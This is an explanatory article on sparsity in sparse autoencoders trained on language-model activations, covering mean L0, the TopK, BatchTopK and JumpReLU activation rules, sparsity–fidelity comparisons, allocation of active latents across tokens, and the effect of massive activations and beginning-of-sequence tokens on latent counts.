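# Mean L0 and the number of active latents per token in sparse dictionaries

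## What L0 counts and how dictionaries set it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, may correspond to something the larger network represents. Papers normally report a dictionary's sparsity as mean L0, the average number of latents active per token of text. The number active on any one token can be far from that average.

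### From tokens to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each layer it computes an activation vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Interpreting that vector one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network with more features to represent than neurons gives each feature a direction in activation space, so that every neuron takes part in many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such directions, and Anthropic split a layer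 of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

The autoencoder has two halves. For an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, an encoder computes $M$ latent activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and a decoder turns them back into a vector of the original size:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The expression inside the brackets gives every latent a pre-activation, a score for how well $x$ matches that latent. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero and leaves the rest non-negative. The decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by its latent's direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$, then sums the results and adds a constant vector. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$.

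Reconstruction becomes trivial, and therefore pointless, as the number of active latents approaches the length of the activation vector, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A handful of active latents gives a description short enough for a person to inspect, but sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could assign a separate latent to every possible vector. It would then reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token while revealing no structure.

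### The count on one token and its mean

The per-token count is the number of latents with non-zero activation on a token:

$$L_0(x) = \#\{\,i : f_i(x) > 0\,\}$$

Mean L0 averages it over the $N$ tokens of an evaluation set:

$$\text{mean } L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} L_0(x_t)$$

There is no reason to expect every input to activate the same number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of images of handwritten digits, where a 1 may need fewer degrees of freedom than an 8.

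Mean L0 depends on both the dictionary and the text, because it is an average over particular tokens. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) computed it on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding the special tokens for padding and for the start and end of a sequence. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) set aside a billion tokens of educational web text for evaluation.

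The invented example below shows two dictionaries of nine latents on the same four tokens. The second and fourth columns list the active latents by number.

| Token | Active in dictionary A | Count | Active in dictionary B | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1, 4, 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| enzyme | 2, 5, 8 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 6 |
| binds | 3, 5, 9 | 3 | 1, 5, 7, 9 | 4 |
| . | 1, 6, 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
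| Mean | | 3 | | 3 |

Both dictionaries have a mean L0 of 3, though no token in B has a count of 3. The match goes further than the mean: latents 1, 5 and 7 each fire on two tokens in A and on two tokens in B, and every other latent fires once in each. This follows from the definition. Summing over latents instead of tokens gives

$$\text{mean } L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. So mean L0 depends only on how often each latent fires. Whether the latents fire together on a few tokens or spread themselves evenly makes no difference to it.

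### How each activation rule sets the count

Together, $\sigma$ and the training loss determine how many latents are active. Suppose a dictionary has five latents, with pre-activations of 9, 7, 6, 3 and 1 on a first token and 8, 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 on a second.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the oldest of the rules in current use for language models. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the first token has five active latents and the second has four. To push the counts down, the training loss adds a penalty to the squared reconstruction error:

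$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty, called L1, is the sum of the activations. It replaces the count in training because the count changes only in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. A larger $\lambda$ drives more pre-activations below zero but doesn't set the count directly, so researchers pick a $\lambda$, train, and measure the resulting mean L0. Because L1 penalizes the size of activations as well as their number, the surviving activations come out too small and the reconstruction suffers. Training can also lower L1 without changing the count by shrinking the encoder's weights and enlarging the decoder's to match, so many implementations hold each latent's direction at length 1.

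**TopK** drops the penalty and fixes the count at $k$. On each token it keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest. The loss is the reconstruction error plus, in practice, a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. With $k = 2$, the first token keeps 9 and 7 and the second keeps 8 and 2. Gao and colleagues took the rule from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey and scaled it to a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Their code applies a ReLU, so the count could fall below $k$ if a token had fewer than $k$ positive pre-activations, but they found the $k$ largest are almost always positive.

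Gao and colleagues note in an appendix that if the encoder has no bias term $b_{enc}$, TopK is equivalent to a threshold that changes from example to example so that exactly $k$ latents pass. In the small example, the threshold is between 6 and 7 on the first token and between 1 and 2 on the second, so an activation of 6 is too weak to count on the first token even though an activation of 2 counts on the second. Gao and colleagues thought that forcing the same $k$ on every token was probably suboptimal, and wrote that ideally the constraint would apply to the expected count.

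*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which pools the pre-activations of all $n$ tokens in a training batch and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. For example, with two tokens and $k = 2$, it keeps four pre-activations. If these are 9, 8, 7 and 6, and three belong to the first token and one to the second, the batch still averages 2 per token. In the experiments, each batch held 4,096 tokens, so at $k = 32$ it kept 131,072 activations.

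Under this rule, the latents active on a token depend on which other tokens are in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule after training with one global threshold. They record the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches, average those values, and keep every activation above the result. A threshold of 5 would reproduce the counts of 3 and 1 above. Because the threshold is fixed, mean L0 on new text can differ slightly from $k$.

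**JumpReLU** gives every latent a threshold of its own, $\theta_i$, and learns it. A pre-activation above the threshold passes unchanged and one below it becomes zero. If all five thresholds were 5, the counts would again be 3 and 1. If training lowered only the fourth latent's threshold to 2, its activation of 3 would pass on the first token and bring that count to 4, while its 0.5 on the second token would still fail. Separating the decision to fire from the strength of firing avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues could then penalize the count itself:

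$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,L_0(x)$$

On any single token, this loss is flat in $\theta_i$ except where it jumps, so ordinary gradient descent cannot train the threshold. The average loss over many tokens does have a slope, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold if activations right at it reduce squared error by less than $\lambda$ on average, and lowers it if they reduce it by more. $\lambda$ therefore sets how much a borderline activation must reduce the error to be kept, and the number of active latents on each token follows from that.

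The drawback is that hitting a chosen mean L0 takes trial and error over $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest a variant that penalizes the squared distance between the count and a target $L^*$, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) adopted a version of it. Both papers write the penalty for a single token. The average of $(L_0(x) - L^*)^2$ over tokens equals the squared gap between mean L0 and $L^*$ plus the variance of the per-token count, so the penalty as written discourages variation between tokens as well as a wrong mean. Counts can still vary in a JumpReLU dictionary trained this way, but the squared penalty favors less variation than the plain penalty does.

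All four rules remain in use. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU with targets from 10 to 150. For Qwen3 models, He and colleagues at Alibaba also chose JumpReLU, but the Qwen team's own collection, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), uses TopK with $k$ at 50 or 100. BatchTopK may be the most common choice among people training their own dictionaries. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners prefer it because it is so much easier to train than JumpReLU. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout, with the same switch to a fixed threshold after training. ReLU with L1 still appears in comparisons such as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trains it alongside JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a form of BatchTopK with nested groups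 of latents.

### Fidelity and the frontier

A low count is worth little if the reconstruction is poor, so papers report mean L0 alongside a measure of fidelity. The simplest is the squared error, normalized by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{normalized error} = \frac{\text{mean of } \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{mean of } \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

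A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the baseline. Some papers call this quantity the fraction of variance unexplained. Subtracting it from 1 gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

These numbers depend only on the size of the errors, although some errors affect the language model much more than others of the same size. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and measure how much its next-token prediction loss rises. The two kinds of measure don't always change together. When He and colleagues doubled the target count from 80 to 160, FVE barely changed, but the model generally predicted better with the reconstruction in place.

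Some papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, defines 100 percent as the original loss and 0 percent as the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. This percentage is less reliable than the raw rise in loss, because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even weak dictionaries score well. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary scored 98.2 percent, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

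Fidelity tends to fall as sparsity increases, so researchers can learn little about a rule from a single dictionary. To compare rules, they fix the dictionary size and train a series of dictionaries with each rule, varying $k$, $\lambda$ or the target count. They plot each dictionary's mean L0 on the horizontal axis and a fidelity measure on the vertical axis, then join the points for each rule into a curve called the sparsity–fidelity frontier. In one series of JumpReLU dictionaries in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), the rise in loss was 0.579 at a mean L0 of 19, 0.365 at 38, 0.221 at 75, 0.116 at 155 and 0.007 at 626. Karvonen and colleagues recommend covering at least the mean L0 range from 20 to 200, and regard a good curve as "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of a good dictionary.

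One rule beats another on this plot if its curve shows less error at the same mean L0. Matching mean L0 takes some care, since only TopK can set it exactly. Gao and colleagues interpolated between trained dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues objected that earlier comparisons had paired dictionaries with noticeably different sparsity, and tuned the JumpReLU penalty to bring mean L0 close to each $k$. More recently, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) set JumpReLU's target count to the $k$ of the other dictionaries. The remaining mismatch can be small. When *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared training rules, TopK dictionaries averaged 63.8 to 64.0 active latents, BatchTopK 63.0 to 65.2, and JumpReLU 65.1 to 66.8.

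All of this matching uses the mean L0, so a single point on the plot doesn't show how the count varies between tokens. In one BatchTopK dictionary, Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. What kinds of tokens produce this spread, and how much do they shift the mean? A variable-count dictionary can also use fewer latents on tokens that gain little from them and more on tokens where they remove more error, which a fixed-count dictionary cannot do. Is it then fair to compare the two at equal mean L0?

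## The arithmetic of sharing latents among tokens

Suppose a dictionary has fixed directions, and $N$ tokens share a budget of $Nk$ active latents. Call the list of active latents and activations on a token its code, and let $E_i(k_i)$ be the smallest squared error that any code with $k_i$ latents leaves on token $i$. The best division of the budget solves

$$\min_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i(k_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i = Nk$$

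The constraint sets mean L0 to $k$ but lets the count $k_i$ vary between tokens. A fixed-count dictionary must also satisfy $k_i = k$ on every token. This even split is one of the divisions the mean constraint allows, so if a dictionary could use any code, letting the count vary would never raise the lowest achievable error at equal mean L0.

### The best division of a budget

The $j$-th latent on token $i$ saves an amount of error $g_i(j) = E_i(j-1) - E_i(j)$. If the last latent on one token saves less than one more latent would save on another, moving it lowers the total. At the best division no such move is left. Provided that each extra latent on a token saves no more than the one before it, some number $\lambda$ then satisfies

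$$g_i(k_i) \;\ge\; \lambda \;\ge\; g_i(k_i+1)$$

for every token, except that a token with no latents only has to satisfy the right-hand part. In other words, the last latent on each token saves about the same amount of error. The savings would be exactly equal if counts could change in tiny steps.

Take two tokens and a budget of four latents, so that mean L0 is 2.

| Latents | Error on A | Saved by the last latent | Error on B | Saved by the last latent |
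|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 10 | |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |

Giving each token two latents leaves a total error of 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. The four largest savings in the table are 9, 3, 2 and 1.5. Choosing those latents gives one to A and three to B, which lowers the total error to 1 + 3.5 = 4.5. Any $\lambda$ between 1 and 1.5 produces this division. If both tokens had B's errors, two latents each would be the best split, and letting the count vary would not reduce the error.

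$\lambda$ acts as a penalty on each active latent. With JumpReLU's plain count penalty, the researcher sets $\lambda$ instead of the budget. At $\lambda = 1.2$, the sum of reconstruction error and penalty is lowest when A uses one latent and B uses three.

The saving from each added latent doesn't always shrink. A token's error might be 10 with no latents, 9 with one and 2 with two, and a method based only on the saving from the next latent would miss the pair. The comparison with the even split still holds, because it requires no assumption about the shape of $E_i$.

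Image-processing researchers posed this problem well before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. In *Learning Dictionary From Signals under Global Sparsity Constraint*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2012) replaced the usual limit on the number of dictionary elements per image patch with a single limit $K$ on the total across all patches. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The first keeps the number of elements in each patch fixed and looks for the best elements to use. The second keeps the number of patches that use each element fixed but changes which patches those are, so the number of elements per patch can change. In photographs, patches around edges ended up with more elements than patches of plain background.

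Meng and colleagues also made artificial signals from 50 known directions and checked how many of these each of six methods recovered. When every signal used exactly three directions, their method came second on average. When 4,500 uses of the directions were spread at random across 1,500 signals, so that some signals used more directions than others, it came first. This ranking fits the arithmetic, since letting the number of latents vary should help only when signals use different numbers of directions, although the margin in the first case was slight.

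### Long vectors and raw error

If token A's activation vector becomes ten times longer but keeps its direction, its squared errors become 100 times larger, at 1,000, 100, 50, 30 and 20. Its four latents now reduce the error by 900, 50, 20 and 10. Even the smallest of these reductions is larger than the 3 from B's first latent, so the best split is four latents for A and none for B, with a total error of 20 + 10 = 30. Two each would leave an error of 55, and the earlier split of one for A and three for B would leave 103.5.

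Relative to its length, A is no harder to describe than before, so dividing each token's error by its squared length gives the earlier answer again. A split of one and three leaves a total normalized error of 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45, while four and none leaves 0.02 + 1 = 1.02. The best split therefore depends on whether the error is raw or normalized per token.

The normalized error that papers usually report divides the total error by a single number for the whole dataset, so the best division of latents among tokens is the same as for raw error. The same is true of FVE. Training usually minimizes raw error too, but TopK gives every token the same number of latents, so a token with a larger activation norm only has more influence on which directions the dictionary learns.

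There is a good argument that raw error puts too much weight on length. Most modern language models use RMSNorm to rescale the activation vector to a standard length before passing it to each layer's components. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the aim is to preserve what the model computes, using four latents for A and none for B is a poor allocation.

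### What the constraints assume about tokens

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) interprets these constraints as beliefs about the data. If reconstruction errors are Gaussian, minimizing squared error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable codes under a prior that falls exponentially as the penalty grows. Each sparsity rule then implies a prior over codes.

TopK applies the constraint $\|z_i\|_0 = K$ to every token separately, where $z_i$ is the code on token $i$ and $\|z_i\|_0$ is its number of active latents. The optimization therefore has a separate Lagrange multiplier for each token. BatchTopK constrains only the average count, so it has one multiplier for the whole batch. In the first example above, with two latents per token, A's multiplier lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and B's between 1.5 and 2. Moving a latent from A to B helps because of this gap, which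 a shared multiplier removes.

The implied prior for TopK puts all its probability on a count of exactly $K$. For BatchTopK, the counts are independent draws from a single distribution with mean $K$. JumpReLU also has a single distribution, but nothing fixes its mean in advance. In each case the constraint or penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

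The appendix writes the BatchTopK prior as $\exp(-\lambda\,|\,\|z_i\|_0 - K\,|)$, which doesn't match the BatchTopK rule. This formula would penalize any token whose count differs from $K$, but BatchTopK constrains only the average count. Enforcing that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier gives a term proportional to $\|z_i\|_0 - K$, without the absolute value, as in the appendix's own table of constraints. The prior then has the same form as JumpReLU's.

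Treating tokens as independent means ignoring their order. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, apply this argument to image patches and prove that shuffling the patches along with their codes leaves the objective unchanged. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, adds loss terms that tie each patch's code to its neighbors' codes.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that standard dictionaries assume a roughly constant count over the course of a text, at odds with their finding that activations grow more complex with position. This assumption is literally true of TopK, but for BatchTopK and JumpReLU the conclusion is stronger than the derivation supports. A single prior distribution over counts can be very wide, and the count also depends on how much each latent reduces the error. If latents reduce error more late in a text, a uniform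 penalty per active latent results in more latents there. Independence does rule out any use of context, so a run of tokens that needed many latents has no bearing on how many the next one receives.

They also prove that too small a count obscures the local geometry of the activations. Suppose the activations near some point vary in $m$ dimensions and the count $K$ is smaller than $m$. A single set of $K$ latents can reconstruct only a $K$-dimensional slice of that neighborhood, so to keep the error low, the dictionary must use different latents for nearly identical inputs. Under TopK this happens on every token whose neighborhood has more than $k$ dimensions, even if simpler tokens need far fewer than $k$ latents.

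### Matching tokens to latents

Nobody computes $E_i(k_i)$ when training a large dictionary, because finding the best set of $k_i$ latents for even one token means searching an enormous number of combinations. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) recasts the problem in a form that can be solved quickly. The pre-activations for a batch of $B$ tokens and $F$ latents form a table with a row for each token and a column for each latent. Each active latent is a match between a row and a column, and the batch has a budget of $M$ matches.

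Ayonrinde borrows names for the possible rules from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router assigns tokens to specialized parts of a network. Token Choice, which is TopK, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each token. Feature Choice keeps the $m$ highest-scoring tokens for each latent. Mutual Choice keeps the $M$ highest scores anywhere in the table, much as BatchTopK does. The rules give different results even on an invented batch of three tokens and three latents with a budget of three.

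| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Token 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

| Rule | Extra constraint | Scores kept | Counts on tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Choice | one latent per token | 9, 6, 5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Feature Choice | one token per latent | 9, 7, 3 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Mutual Choice | none | 9, 7, 6 | 2, 1, 0 |

All three have a mean L0 of 1. Token Choice activates only latent 1 of the three. Feature Choice fixes how often each latent fires, which fixes mean L0 but lets the number of active latents per token vary. In practice, Ayonrinde gives common latents more tokens than rare ones, because an equal allotment recovered over 10 percent less of the language model's loss.

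This method of solving the problem depends on what Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic, the assumption that larger activations contribute more to the reconstruction. Mutual Choice maximizes the sum of the scores it keeps, which is a stand-in for minimizing the error. To see when the stand-in is exact, let $r$ be the part of the activation vector still unexplained, and add a latent with activation $a$ and a direction $d$ of length 1. The error falls by

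$$\|r\|^2 - \|r - a\,d\|^2 = 2a\,\langle r, d\rangle - a^2$$

If all the directions are at right angles, the best activation is $a = \langle r, d\rangle$ whichever other latents are active, and using the latent reduces the raw error by $a^2$. The largest activations then reduce the error most, so keeping the largest ones in the batch solves the allocation problem exactly. An activation threshold of $\theta$ corresponds to a penalty of $\lambda = \theta^2$ per active latent.

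A dictionary has many more directions than the space has dimensions, so its directions overlap. Suppose the activation vector is $(5, 0, 2)$ and three latents have directions $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. Their scores are 5, 4 and 2. If only two latents can be active, selecting the highest scores keeps the first two, which leave a squared error of 4 even with ideal activations. The first and third would leave no error. The second latent scores well only because it points roughly the same way as the first.

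An encoder could avoid this mistake by choosing latents one at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by adapting an older algorithm, matching pursuit. It picks the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. In the example, it would take the first latent and then the third. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), each step lowers the error, so a user can reduce the error after training by adding steps. Other sparse autoencoders don't guarantee this improvement.

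Ayonrinde acknowledges that a weak activation may sometimes matter a great deal. JumpReLU needs a milder version of the assumption, because it compares each latent's activation with that latent's own threshold, not with the activations of latents that have a different natural scale. Even if the assumption is false, it may be a useful shortcut for smaller dictionaries that larger ones could learn to do without.

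### Long tokens in a shared pool

Because BatchTopK selects latents by size, the problem of long vectors also affects the encoder. A pre-activation is an inner product, so apart from the bias it grows in proportion to the length of the input. In the earlier BatchTopK example, two tokens had top scores of 9, 7, 6 and 8, 2, 1, and the first token got three of the four latents. If the second token's vector were ten times longer, its scores would be 80, 20 and 10. The batch would then keep 80, 20, 10 and 9, giving the second token three latents. TopK with a count of two would keep the same latents in both cases.

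Ayonrinde removed this effect by scaling every activation vector to length 1 before training. Naihin and Stambler changed the score to $\|x\|^a \cos(x, w_i)$, multiplied by a learned scale, plus a bias, where $w_i$ is the encoder's direction for latent $i$. Setting $a = 1$ gives the usual inner product, and setting $a = 0$ ignores the length of $x$. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B, with an average of 80 active latents per token. The exponent was learned during training and ended at about 0.26.

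The two scores led to very different counts. On tokens where latents found only in the new dictionary were active, the standard dictionary used 328 latents per token and the new one used 122. Most of the standard dictionary's latents had no counterpart in the new one, and 86 percent of the activations of these unmatched latents fell on the longest quarter of tokens. The extra latents there did little to improve reconstruction. Both dictionaries explained about 77 percent of the variance overall, and on the longest quarter the standard dictionary's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs.

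That is direct evidence that when the number of active latents varies between tokens, it can depend on a token's length instead of how many latents the token needs. But competition between tokens is only part of the problem. Naihin and Stambler also tested how well a single latent could identify a labeled concept, such as the language of a text. The new score improved accuracy by 14 to 15 points in the main BatchTopK experiment, and by 5 to 7 points under TopK, where long tokens cannot take latents from short ones.

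The length of a token's input vector can also set the number of active latents, without any comparison between tokens. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) proposes top-AFA, a rule that selects latents so that the length of the code matches the length of the input. Making the input ten times longer also makes its activations about ten times larger, so the number of active latents should barely change. On GPT-2, top-AFA matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK.

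### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee that a variable count does no worse than a fixed one compares the best possible codes. It also holds when the directions are learned, as long as the codes can be chosen freely, because any dictionary and codes that satisfy a limit on each token also satisfy the total. In a sparse autoencoder, the codes are constrained by the encoder, which computes every score in a single step, and by the selection rule, which determines which latents stay active. With the same weights, TopK and BatchTopK produce different codes, and generally no setting of a BatchTopK encoder's weights would reproduce everything a TopK encoder does. The fixed-count options are therefore no longer a subset of the variable-count ones, so the proof no longer applies.

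O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the shortfall is unavoidable. They consider sparse codes with up to $K \ge 2$ active entries, compressed into fewer dimensions in a way that still allows exact recovery in principle. An encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover all of these codes. The linear map cannot add dimensions, so its scores lie in a lower-dimensional space than the codes. The theorem doesn't establish whether fixed or variable counts lose more from this, so the loss could shrink, cancel or enlarge the advantage of a variable count.

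The selection rule also affects which latents a dictionary learns during training. A latent that is rarely selected receives little learning signal and may never develop. When Naihin and Stambler limited their two dictionaries to the 8,661 latents that had a close match in both, the gap in concept accuracy shrank from 14.9 points to 2, so nearly all of the difference came from latents that only one dictionary had learned. TopK and BatchTopK likewise each train their own set of directions rather than dividing a budget over a common set. The allocation argument gives a reason to expect lower error from variable counts, but experiments are needed to test whether trained dictionaries achieve it.

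### Rare, strong latents

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, raise a related objection to selection across a batch. They worry that it creates an "activation lottery", in which latents that fire rarely but very strongly crowd out weaker ones that fire often and carry more information. Their remedy, Sampled-SAE, first scores each latent by its activity over the whole batch. It keeps a pool of the $K\ell$ highest-scoring latents, where $K$ is the average number of active latents per token and $\ell$ sets the size of the pool, and then runs BatchTopK within that pool. If $\ell$ is large enough to include every latent, the method is the same as ordinary BatchTopK.

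They tried four scores. Two measure the total size of a latent's activations, one as the square root of the sum of squares and the other as the sum of squares plus a constant. The third is the entropy of a latent's activations over the batch, and the fourth is uniform, which amounts to picking latents at random. The first two always rank latents in the same order, so they are in effect one method, and their reported probing accuracies are identical.

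That score also does less to counter the lottery than Oozeer and colleagues suggest. A latent with activation 100 on 5 percent of tokens has a mean squared activation of 500 across all tokens, while one with activation 10 on half the tokens has 50. The score therefore favors the first latent, although they write that it favors the second.

The experiments used layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 65,536 latents, an average of 60 active latents per token and 25 million training tokens. At $\ell = 5$, only 300 latents could fire anywhere in a batch of 4,096 tokens. The results below compare that setting, with the square root of the sum of squares as the score, to BatchTopK.

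| Measure | Sampled-SAE, $\ell = 5$ | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| Concept accuracy from five latents | 0.851 | 0.802 |
| Concept accuracy from ten latents | 0.856 | 0.876 |

The restricted pool nearly doubled the unexplained variance. It helped a classifier limited to five latents, but the advantage disappeared by ten. The table reports the value of $\ell$ that gave the highest accuracy. Sampled-SAE also reduced feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Its latents were less reproducible. When the researchers retrained with a different random seed, the average similarity between each latent and its closest match was 0.18, compared with 0.28 for BatchTopK.

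A more direct test of the lottery would use data where every feature's strength and frequency are known. Oozeer and colleagues built such a dataset, with 1,024 features divided into rare and frequent, strong and weak. BatchTopK explained about 99 percent of its variance, but the Sampled-SAEs trained so badly that the researchers postponed the planned comparison of recovered features. None of these experiments included a TopK dictionary, so they don't show whether the lottery harms a variable-count dictionary more than a fixed count would.

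## Counts at the start of a sequence and on high-norm tokens

Many language models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Trained dictionaries that can vary the number of active latents per token use unusually few on it. Bussmann and colleagues plotted BatchTopK counts ranging from one to more than 80 and found a separate peak at the low end, which they attribute to BOS tokens. The peak's size supports this, since it contains close to 1 in 128 of the tokens and the sequences were up to 128 tokens long.

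Ayonrinde found a similar pattern with Mutual Choice on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using sequences of 64 tokens. The histogram of active latents per token has two peaks, and the lower one comes from the BOS token, which activated about 10 latents. Ayonrinde notes that an ideal dictionary would need only one and suggests this as a test for future methods. Shorter training may explain part of the excess, since Ayonrinde trained on about 15 million tokens (10,000 steps of 1,536 tokens) and Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion.

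BOS is easy to reconstruct because its activation vector at any given layer is the same in every sequence. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, and nothing comes before BOS. A dictionary can learn one latent that points in the direction of this vector and reproduce it almost perfectly, but a TopK dictionary with $k = 32$ still has to activate 32 latents on BOS.

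Both experiments rescaled activation vectors before encoding them. The raw BOS vector usually has a much larger norm than other tokens' vectors, and high-norm vectors can activate many latents in variable-count dictionaries trained on raw activations. The low counts on BOS may therefore not hold for those dictionaries.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

The extra length comes from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of an activation vector. They can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in the Llama and Qwen models.

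Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. Massive activations come mainly from one or two early feed-forward blocks. Such a block multiplies two projections of its input together, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For each affected position $c$ in the vector, the output is approximately

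$$\lambda_c\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction that all the affected positions share, and $\lambda_c$ is very large. Only a few tokens align well with $s$. Those tokens get extreme values in the same few positions, in nearly fixed proportions.

Later blocks only add to the vector, so the extreme values persist until a late block adds values of opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks introduces them and the 62nd removes them. In Qwen3 8B, the 14th of 72 blocks introduces them and the 70th and 72nd remove them. The training data for a dictionary on a middle layer therefore includes these values, while the data for one at the very start of the model may not.

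When the model normalizes a vector with extreme values, those values dominate the result, making it nearly constant regardless of the token. The first position can therefore look much the same in every sequence, even when the model adds no BOS token and the text starts with an ordinary word.

The same tokens usually act as attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each attention head distributes weights that must add up to 1 over the current and earlier tokens, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere, and it can put it on a sink. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarizes one proposed benefit, that attending to the first token keeps the representations of different tokens from mixing too much as they pass through the layers. Sun and colleagues could suppress massive activations and attention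 sinks independently without making the model worse at predicting text. They conclude that the two coincide largely because modern models normalize the input to each block.

### Low error at the first position

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's vectors at the first position are generally more than ten times as long as those at later positions, except in the early layers and the final layer. Their dictionaries reconstructed these vectors with very low normalized error, but replacing them with the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more at the first position than at later ones.

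If a vector is ten times the usual length, an error of 1 percent of its squared length equals the entire squared length of an ordinary vector. Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component at the first position mainly serves attention at later tokens. A low count of active latents on BOS, even with a low normalized error, is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has captured everything the model uses there.

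The first position also affects counts on other tokens. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active latents in several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The third most frequent was always a latent for the first position. Its activation there was usually between 14.6 and 14.8, but it also fired weakly on later tokens, so it was active on about 30 percent of tokens. The weak activations had no apparent meaning. Gao and colleagues think they are interference from other vectors that partly overlap with the first-position direction.

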